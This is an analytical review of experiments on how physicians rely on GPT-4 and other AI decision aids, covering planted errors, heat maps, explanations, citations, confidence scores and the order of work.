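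A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 on decisions about care. In one example, doctors happen to find a two-centimetre nodule in the upper part of a patient's lung. It could well be cancer, but the best plan depends on the patient. An immediate biopsy may suit someone who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may suit someone with a short life expectancy. For each of the five cases, a panel of five experts agreed on a list of reasonable answers that would earn points.

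The 46 physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and the 46 without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The scoring lists included more good answers than anyone was likely to give, so the low percentages don't mean poor care. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that using it may have made them pause and consider the patient's circumstances. If so, asking physicians to think for two more minutes might have had some of the same benefit.

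The scoring favoured the LLM group more clearly in this trial. Physicians lost no points for wrong answers, and the investigators acknowledge that those with GPT-4 may have scored better merely by writing more. A physician could have copied a harmful suggestion next to a sensible one without being penalised, so the trial could detect the benefits of the advice but only some of its harms.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that the two trials may differ because of the task, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the model. The task is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the management trial also included questions about diagnosis, and GPT-4 raised scores on those by 12.1 points, about twice as much as on the management questions. Scoring is a more plausible explanation, since the diagnostic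 trial allowed only three diagnoses and three next steps, which limited how much a longer answer could raise the score. The confidence intervals of the two trials also overlap, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

### Changed decisions about chest pain

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) recorded what physicians thought before they consulted the LLM, which neither of the two trials above did. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient who described tiredness and breathlessness after a walk and had a family history of heart disease. They answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. For the first two questions, everyone saw the same prepared advice, and for the last two they questioned GPT-4 themselves.

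The actor was a white man for half of the physicians and a Black woman for the rest. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. These improvements were about the same, so there was no sign that the advice introduced or worsened a bias, but such an effect would be easy to miss with only one case and 25 physicians in each group.

Much of the improvement came from the first question, which asked where to send the patient. Only 12% of physicians at first chose the right answer, the emergency department with a full dose of aspirin. Most wanted a stress test within two or three days.

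Goh and colleagues conclude that physicians are willing to change their decisions and do not simply anchor on their first answer. The figures only partly support this. Physicians averaged about 1.8 wrong answers out of four at first and about 1.1 at the end, a net correction of roughly 40%. If GPT-4's advice was right on every question and nobody gave up a right answer, the RAIR was about 0.4, which would mean that physicians kept more wrong answers than they corrected despite receiving correct advice.

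The study provides little evidence about overreliance, because the investigators did not deliberately include wrong advice. It also had no group that answered a second time without advice. GPT-4 received a written summary that mentioned an abnormality in the heart tracing, while the physicians had to find it in the tracing themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the patient's risk category was the same with or without the abnormality. But some physicians may have changed their answers because the advice included a finding they had missed. They would not get that help in a clinic where nobody had noticed the abnormality.

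### Whether training explains the different results

If physicians gained little from GPT-4 because they used it badly, training should help, and a trial in Pakistan seems to support this. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 60 physicians trained in AI, including LLMs, of whom 58 completed the study. Between December 2024 and May 2025, each had 75 minutes to work on up to six cases, with or without access to an LLM. The mean score was 71.4% with the LLM and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2), and time per case hardly differed.

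The table compares the three trials. The last column shows the physicians' gain divided by the LLM's lead over physicians without it, using the adjusted differences.

| Trial | Physicians without LLM | Physicians with LLM | LLM alone | Share of the LLM's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh: diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 13% |
| Goh: management (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | about 90% |
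| Pakistan: diagnosis (means) | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | about 70% |

The physicians in Pakistan had much more to gain, since the LLM alone scored about 39 points higher than physicians without it. They also made much better use of the LLM. If they had gained only 13% of its lead, as in Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial, they would have outscored the physicians without it by about 5 points instead of 27.5.

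Training may be the reason, but both groups had received it, so the trial did not test this. The abstract's conclusion that the result underscores a critical need for AI education goes further than the design allows. Physicians may also defer more readily to an LLM on cases they find difficult, and the low scores without one suggest that these cases were difficult for them. In Goh and colleagues' management trial, physicians had only basic instruction and technical support, yet they came close to GPT-4's own score. The shares from both Goh trials are very imprecise, but long training does not seem necessary for a large gain.

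The diagnostic trial offers a slight hint that training physicians to use LLMs might help. Physicians who already used the LLM at least monthly scored 5 points higher with it than without it, while the others scored about the same either way. The confidence interval for the experienced group ran from −7 to 16, so this could easily be chance. To test whether training helps, investigators would have to randomise training as well as access to an LLM. If it does, the LLM should raise scores more among trained physicians than among untrained ones.

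If physicians closed more of the gap with the LLM after training, that would not show they had learned to recognise its mistakes. A course that taught them to copy the LLM's answers would produce the same improvement on cases where it does much better than they do.

### Deliberate errors in GPT-4o's advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested what physicians trained to use LLMs do when the LLM is wrong (*Trust or Verify*, 2025, later published in NEJM AI). The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

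Each physician had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult prepared recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The investigators planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for 22 physicians, and planted none for the other 22. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that a trained doctor should be able to identify. The cases came in random order to make it harder for participants to work out which recommendations were wrong.

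The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mean score of 84.9% for physicians given error-free advice and 73.3% for those given advice that contained errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

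These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half the advice in the flawed set was sound. If the harm was confined to the three cases with errors, physicians lost about 28 points on the score in those cases and about 37 on the leading diagnosis. The second figure is close to the roughly 40-point drop that Gaube and colleagues found when radiologists received wrong advice on chest X-rays. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read a flawed recommendation.

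No group in the trial worked without AI, so it measures the harm of wrong advice compared with right advice but cannot show whether physicians would have done better with no advice. If similar physicians would have scored 65% on these cases without AI, for example, even the flawed advice improved their work on balance, but if they would have scored 80%, it made their work worse.

The physicians' missing unaided score also determines how many errors a hospital could tolerate. If physicians score 84.9% with right advice and 28 points less with wrong advice, and would score 74% on their own, the advice helps on balance as long as fewer than about 39% of recommendations are wrong. If they would score 80% on their own, the limit is about 18%. These limits assume that errors are equally likely in every case. An LLM's errors are probably more common in difficult cases, where unaided physicians would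 also do badly, so wrong advice would lower their scores less.

This trial has no score for physicians without AI. In the earlier trial in Pakistan, physicians without an LLM scored 42.6%, far below even the group here that received three wrong recommendations. But physicians with an LLM also scored much lower in the earlier trial (71.4%, compared with 84.9% here), so the cases, the participants or the grading must have differed. The comparison is too weak to establish a benefit, but it is a good reason not to interpret the 14-point difference as the harm of using AI.

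Wrong AI advice still had a large effect on physicians in the trial after 20 hours of training, which included practice in evaluating AI output. Because every participant was trained, the trial cannot show whether training reduced this effect. Untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points, or the same.

### Whether the harm is specific to AI

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A misleading referral letter or a mistaken colleague can have the same effect. If that fully explains the trial's result, "automation bias" is the wrong name for it, because it would not matter that the advice came from a machine.

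To settle the dispute, investigators would need a group that received identical flawed recommendations but believed that an experienced colleague had written them. If this group also lost about 14 points, the harm would come from the wrong information, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue. If it lost much less, physicians would be giving the AI undue credit. A complete experiment would also need a group without advice, to test whether AI with this many errors is better or worse than no AI.

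Gaube and colleagues have already run the first comparison for chest X-rays, and labelling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to accuracy. This result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although a short piece of advice on an X-ray resembles a conversation with a colleague less than an LLM's answer does. If doctors check a colleague's advice as poorly as an AI's, hospitals will achieve more by having them practise testing any suggestion against the patient's findings than by warning them about AI in particular.

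Wrong advice from an LLM may do more harm than wrong advice from a colleague, because the harm to patients depends on how often such advice reaches doctors as well as on how persuasive it is. Few doctors ask a colleague about every patient, but they can ask an LLM about all of them, and many doctors may receive the same wrong answer.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment, includes a comparison group without AI. Physicians questioned a simulated patient, voiced by GPT-4o, about difficult cases. The investigators randomly assigned each case to real-time AI assistance or to none. They expected assistance to raise accuracy and also to make physicians more likely to submit a wrong diagnosis that the AI had suggested. The design can therefore measure both benefit and overreliance. However, the unassisted physicians had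 no outside diagnostic aids, so the comparison favours the AI more than the one in Goh and colleagues' study, where the control group could use UpToDate and Google.

### Patient labels that the results contradicted

In all of these trials, physicians had to recognise wrong advice from the case itself. In practice, they might also notice over time that patients do not respond as the AI predicted. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether this happens. The AI was fictitious and much simpler than an LLM. It gave each patient one of two labels without explaining why, and physicians could not ask it questions.

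The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 labelled highly sensitive to the drug and 30 labelled less sensitive. They decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not affect recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for patients with each label from 0 to 100.

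| | Highly sensitive label | Low sensitivity label | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from almost half of the patients with the low-sensitivity label. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most patients with the other label and believed it worked.

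The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the AI's error. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive to the drug, and about 19 of the 30 recovered. She treated only about 17 of the 30 other patients, and about 14 of the 30 recovered. The first group recovered more often because she had given the drug to more of them. To see that the label was wrong, she had to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone, which were about 70% in both groups.

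The second experiment was harder still, because it required comparing treated patients with untreated ones. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, enough patients to rule out an effect of more than roughly 25 points. The average ratings of 67.6 and 47.2 were far above that. The ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive were nearly the same in the two experiments, and close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have rated how often treated patients got better and ignored the untreated ones.

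These physicians got feedback after every patient and still misjudged the labels, although Berger and colleagues suspect that feedback would help people work better with AI. The physicians learned what had happened to each patient but had to work out from dozens of results that the AI had been wrong. A hospital that wants doctors to learn from outcomes would therefore do better to calculate recovery rates by label and treatment than to rely on the doctors' impressions.

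In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general views of AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in a 2025 study of ordinary internet users, with a classification that they did not explicitly describe as the work of an AI. This again suggests, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue, that the problem is broader than trust in machines.

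The experiments were very artificial. The participants came from the survey platform Prolific and stated their own profession, and they had none of the patient history that a doctor would normally use. They did not know whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues think most participants probably assumed someone had, which would be a sensible assumption about a system in a hospital. The experiments had no group without labels, so the results cannot show how much the labels added to the ordinary tendency to overrate a drug when many patients recover.

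### Newer models and rarer errors

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now well behind the newest models, so the scores in these trials are a poor guide to how a current LLM would perform alone. GPT-4 itself also changed over time. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* found that its answers to practice questions for the British medical licensing exam improved significantly over 18 months, while OpenAI updated the model without publishing the changes. Updates can also make particular advice worse. When Goh and colleagues gave ChatGPT their chest-pain case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. A hospital that tested the earlier version would therefore have approved advice that its doctors might no longer get.

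Physicians' responses to wrong advice may change less than the models do. The Lahore group's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1, but the investigators again planted errors in three of six cases, so neither trial shows what physicians do when errors are rare.

As a program becomes more reliable, its remaining errors probably become harder to catch, partly because people check it less. The obvious mistakes are also likely to disappear first, leaving those on cases that doctors find difficult too.

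But the total harm can still fall. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half of the recommendations were wrong and physicians lost about 18 correct diagnoses per 100 cases. If a better model were wrong in 2 cases out of 100, doctors who always followed it would lose at most two correct diagnoses per 100. Patients would be much safer than with the trial's flawed advice, although the doctors' review would no longer protect them from the remaining errors.

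In a written case, somebody has already collected the relevant findings. In practice, even a better model would depend on the doctor's summary, and a doctor seeing a breathless patient may never have asked about black stools. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about errors that occur when an LLM reasons correctly from an incomplete account of the patient. Such errors may become more important as models improve.

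## Experiments on explanations, confidence scores and cited sources

If an AI explains its advice, an expert may be better able to tell good advice from bad. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their programs' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. If explanations help experts judge advice, both RAIR and RSR should rise, because experts would accept more good advice and less bad advice. If explanations merely make advice more persuasive, RAIR should rise and RSR should fall.

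Developers can show an AI's reasons in several ways, and an expert would need a different clue to spot an error in each.

| Display | What the expert sees | What could give an error away |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colours over the parts of an image that influenced the prediction most | Colour on a part that has nothing to do with the disease |
| Similar cases | Images of other patients with the predicted diagnosis | Obvious differences from the patient's own image |
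| Confidence score | A percentage or rating | A low score |
| Written reasons | A paragraph linking findings to the diagnosis | A finding that the patient does not have |
| Citations | Passages from guidelines, textbooks or case reports | A passage that does not support the answer for this patient |

Many errors can't be detected from a heat map. If a program mistakes fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, the heat map will probably highlight the lungs, just as it would if the patient had pneumonia.

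### Heat maps from a biased program

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at Michigan tested heat maps with AI errors that should have been easier to spot. Their experiment, published in JAMA in December 2023, ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who completed at least one case. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

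The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard program, and three with predictions from a program the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased program rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

| Correct diagnoses | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
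| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, and adding heat maps reduced that loss by about 2 points. This improvement was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Heat maps may therefore help more than the average suggests, but clinicians who had them still did clearly worse than with no AI. There was no sign that heat maps made the AI more persuasive, because accuracy was slightly higher with them for both programs. Perhaps most clinicians paid little attention to the heat maps.

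The age-biased program's heat maps gave a clue to its bias by colouring the bones, whose density reflects age, instead of the lungs. But AuntMinnie reports that two thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A clinician who had never heard of this problem might take colour on the ribs for a quirk of the software. Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is meant to communicate before they can use it.

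Heat maps themselves can also be unreliable. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested seven methods of producing them for chest X-rays and warned that such methods can mislead. If a map sometimes highlights the wrong place when the advice is right, clinicians have some reason to ignore a misplaced highlight the next time they see one.

### Four displays for skin images

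*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

In one experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 images of moles showed a melanoma. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. With its help, participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each display.

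| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong, as one would expect from persuasion. The text still had the best average accuracy because the AI was right five times out of six. If people respond in the same way at other error rates, the text does better than the prediction alone until the AI is wrong in about 42% of cases. At that error rate, people would do better with no AI than with either display. A reader who saw only average accuracy would therefore choose the text, although it misled people the most when the AI was wrong.

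Checking the text would not have helped participants much. GPT-4V had to explain a prediction that another program had already made, so its text supported that prediction whether it was right or wrong. When the program wrongly classified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, the text correctly described the mole as asymmetrical. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented signs, but often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see. The similar images also all had the diagnosis that the program had predicted, so participants never saw a lookalike with a different diagnosis.

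In the second, harder experiment, 153 primary care physicians wrote down up to three diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the text, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while laypeople use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

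That may be true, but these physicians had very little accuracy to lose. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of each physician's 12 images. If physicians were right on 11.5% of those images without AI, wrong advice could have overturned only about 44 correct answers in the whole experiment, or about 11 for each display. Replacing a physician's wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would not have lowered the score. By contrast, the clinicians in Jabbour's study were right 73% of the time without AI, and wrong advice made them much less accurate.

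Xu and colleagues also report that the most deferential participants were the least accurate without AI. They classed a participant as deferential if she was right only on images where the AI was right. But a physician who is right about one time in nine will probably be wrong on every image the AI gets wrong, even if she ignores its advice. Among physicians, then, the finding is partly a result of the definition. The same problem affects the comparison with 320 medical students, who were more often deferential than the physicians.

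The text did appear to have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the text (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). This would help a physician decide which patients to refer to a dermatologist, even if her own diagnoses were no better.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Citations should be harder to fit to a wrong answer than GPT-4V's text was, because they quote sources that the AI did not write. Chanda and colleagues tested citations with CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, gives the passages it finds to an LLM (Llama-4 Scout in this experiment), and shows the LLM's answer with the passages the LLM cited.

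The 46 physicians, most of them experienced in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer, and judged whether each passage cited contained enough information to support CORA's answer. Then they kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions.

| | Finally right | Finally wrong |
|---|---|---|
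| First right | 498 | 23 |
| First wrong | 110 | 105 |

The table alone is not enough to calculate reliance, which also depends on whether CORA was right. Of the 215 answers that were wrong at first, CORA was right on 171, and physicians corrected 110 of these, which gives a RAIR of 64.3%. Of the 521 answers that were right at first, CORA was wrong on 48, and physicians kept 31 of these, which gives an RSR of 64.6%. Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but only 17 of these changes count as lost self-reliance, because only those followed wrong advice. In the other six cases, CORA had agreed with the right answer and the physician changed it anyway, perhaps after misreading a citation or having second thoughts.

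Both rates depended strongly on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | Citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| RSR | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw support corrected 77% of their wrong answers when CORA was right, but gave up 65% of their right answers when it was wrong.

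An accurate citation can still mislead. Suppose an LLM recommends doxycycline for a pregnant woman with acne and cites a guideline passage that recommends it for acne. The passage matches the drug and the disease but does not mention pregnancy, during which doctors normally avoid doxycycline. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians in their study did not reliably distinguish a passage on the right topic from one that establishes the answer.

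The physicians' judgement of the citations had some value, but they gave it too much weight. In the 219 cases where only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right 84% of the time if a citation seemed to support it and 67% of the time if none did, so it was right more often than the physicians in both groups. Yet physicians gave up their answer in 75% of the cases with apparent support and corrected or abandoned it in only 25% of the others.

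CORA alone was right on 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), about five points better than the physicians with its help. The physicians missed 61 of CORA's corrections and gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice. Underreliance therefore lost them more than three times as many correct answers as false reliance, which the preprint's title emphasises. CORA might not keep this lead in a clinic, because the researchers drew the questions from the 45% of their collection for which CORA had rated its sources sufficient.

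The figures for wrong advice are imprecise because they rest on only 23 and 25 decisions. The confidence interval for the RSR of 35% runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomise support. A physician already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have read its citations more generously, making the perceived support partly a result of her reliance rather than its cause. The physicians also had to rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, which is more checking than most would do at work.

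No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment cannot show how much difference the citations made. Chanda and colleagues cite a study by Ding and colleagues in which people trusted an LLM's answers more when they came with citations, even when the citations were random. But those participants were not experts, and the study measured stated trust instead of decisions.

In a 2025 experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists were much more reluctant to change their answers, with an RSR of 85.6% but a RAIR of only 10.0%. The two rates add up to less than 100%, so there is no sign that the dermatologists could tell good advice from bad.

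### A record of searches and calculations

An LLM that uses other software can show a record of each search and calculation. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a young woman with poorly controlled asthma and a very fast heartbeat. OpenAI's o3 first considered adenosine, the usual drug, then searched the guidelines, found a warning against using it in patients with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician can quickly check this reason against the patient's history and the guideline.

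Three physicians ranked answers from o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt them. The answers were to 315 cases with images, taken from medical examinations and similar sources. The physicians also compared the reasoning of the two versions of o3 and preferred the version with tools in 265 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

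Yan and colleagues called it overreliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first, and aversion when she ranked a right answer second or third. Physicians showed overreliance on 23.9% of the wrong answers from o3 with tools and 27.4% of those from o3 without tools. They showed aversion to 4.6% of the right answers from o3 with tools and 52.9% of those from o3 without tools.

The definitions exaggerate both overreliance and aversion. Physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, and this counted as overreliance. If both versions of o3 were right, only one could be ranked first, and the other's lower rank counted as aversion. The 52.9% may therefore mostly reflect physicians' preference for an equally correct answer from the version with tools. Physicians also never recorded their own answers, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated.

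The version with tools was right in only 34.9% of cases and wrong in about 205, yet physicians preferred its reasoning in all but 50 cases. Even if its answer was wrong in all 50, they preferred its reasoning in about three quarters of the cases it got wrong. The alternative was probably wrong too in many of those cases, but the record of searches did not deter the physicians.

The record exposed some errors. In 15 of the 50 cases, physicians objected that the model had misapplied the evidence it found, and in ten they objected that its description of the image did not fit. But the tools also improved the answers, since o3 was right in only about 22% of cases without them. To find out what the record itself contributes, researchers would have to show physicians the same answers with and without it.

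### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so a calibrated program is right in 80% of the cases it scores at 80%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes this as the usual ideal, but calibration alone does not make a score useful. A program that is right in 80% of cases and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but an expert can't use its score to decide which patients to look at again. To be useful, the scores also have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

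*MedJev* (2026) tested a program for medical images whose confidence scores do differ in this way. The program was right on 62.3% of all 36,286 test examples, but on the 14.4% it was most confident about, it was right 92.7% of the time. A hospital could let the program answer those cases and refer the rest to clinicians. Clinicians would then still handle about 86% of cases, with advice from the program that would be right only about 57% of the time.

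General-purpose models are worse at rating their own confidence. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) had three models rate their confidence in a diagnosis from 1 to 5. Each model's average rating was between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings hardly varied, even between cases that dermatologists found easy and cases they found difficult. A clinic that referred patients only when the model's confidence was low would miss many difficult cases.

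If a well-calibrated program assigns 95% confidence to its answers on 200 images, about ten of those answers will be wrong, and a busy clinician who sees such high scores has good reason not to look for the errors. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested the effect of showing an AI's certainty. In one, showing it improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the certainty shown was high. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's certainty was low.

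Showing uncertainty, however, can lead to underreliance. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports a randomised trial in which pharmacists checked whether simulated prescriptions contained the right medication. They more often rejected correctly filled prescriptions, against the AI's advice, when it displayed its uncertainty. Without that display, they relied on the AI too much, especially when it missed an error. A pharmacy may prefer underreliance, since rejecting a correct prescription usually leads only to a second check.

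If people rely on an AI too little, exaggerated confidence may improve their decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a 2022 study in which people were more accurate with an AI that overstated its confidence. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study might also have scored higher if CORA had looked more certain. But the same exaggeration would do harm with a weaker program, or for patients on whom a generally good program performs poorly.

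People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants who were not clinicians judged whether an AI was right and received immediate feedback. Their judgements improved even when high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. A radiologist who seldom hears about the cancers she missed has much less chance to learn this way.

Advice also affects clinicians' confidence. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference was borderline significant, and their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right. Greater trust and confidence are a benefit only if they rise more for right advice than for wrong advice, though an earlier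 experiment with 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), presented them as a benefit of explanations.

### When a display makes errors easier to find

Explanations do not always improve people's accuracy beyond what the AI's answer alone achieves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the participants, who were not clinicians, became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate, and these effects did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect AI answers.

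More specific explanations may work better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on question answering outside medicine, found that explanations increased appropriate switching by 12% when they referred to specific evidence in the question. People can check such an explanation against the question, which takes much less effort than working out the answer from scratch.

A display is therefore most likely to help when it makes errors easier to detect. The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment could have helped clinicians who knew what colour on the bones meant. GPT-4V's paragraphs were easy to read but did not make errors easier to detect, because the features they mentioned were often partly there. Citations can help with some errors, since a physician can compare a passage with the patient, but the physician still has to notice what the passage leaves out.

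Some designs might make that comparison easier. Chanda and colleagues suggest warning physicians when a search has found only weak evidence, and showing whether a source establishes the answer or only covers the same topic. Xu and colleagues suggest showing conflicting features when a clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. For the pregnant woman with acne, software could display "pregnant" next to the recommendation, with a note that the cited passage does not cover pregnancy. A physician could check that in seconds. Software that can reliably give such a warning might also avoid the mistake, so the warnings would be most useful where the AI can identify a gap in its evidence but cannot fill it.

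None of these studies varied both the answer and the evidence in the way needed to test such designs. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and with no passages. Such an experiment should also measure how long physicians take, because in a busy clinic they are unlikely to catch many errors using a warning that takes ten minutes to read.

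## Experiments on the order of work, prompts to think, and division of cases

A hospital can also change the clinician's working procedure without changing the advice or how it is displayed. If she records her own answer before she sees the AI's, she should be less likely to anchor on the AI's answer. If a prompt interrupts her when the advice is doubtful, she may check an answer she would otherwise have accepted. If the AI decides some cases alone, nobody has to judge its advice in those cases.

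### Answering before or after the AI

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. An AI model gave each finding a percentage and marked it with a red triangle if the percentage was 60 or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers first, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise.

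Radiologists who saw the AI output from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, and those who answered first reported 65%. Comparing findings just below and just above the 60% threshold helps to isolate the influence of the triangle, because the model scores them almost the same. Among radiologists who saw the output from the start, the share of findings reported rose by 28 points, from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose by 15 points, from 25% to 40%. Seeing the triangle early therefore seems to have added about 13 points to the increase. The effect came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

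Answering before seeing the AI output made radiologists less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, radiologists who answered first were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its output from the start. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. These differences are small and imprecise, but at face value, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and in this experiment it was wrong on about 6%.

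The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to say they would ask a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step made no clear difference to speed. Their median time was 152 seconds per X-ray, compared with 139 for the other group, but individual speeds varied widely.

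### GPT-4 as a first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders of work with an LLM. Without retraining GPT-4, they gave it long instructions to analyse a case independently and then compare its analysis with the physician's. The comparison listed every diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it.

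In the first-opinion workflow, physicians pasted the case into the AI system, read its analysis and wrote their answers. They could also ask for the comparison. In the second-opinion workflow, physicians first answered using conventional resources, then pasted in the case and their answers. They read the AI's analysis and the comparison, then kept or revised their answers. Both groups could question the AI before submitting their final answers.

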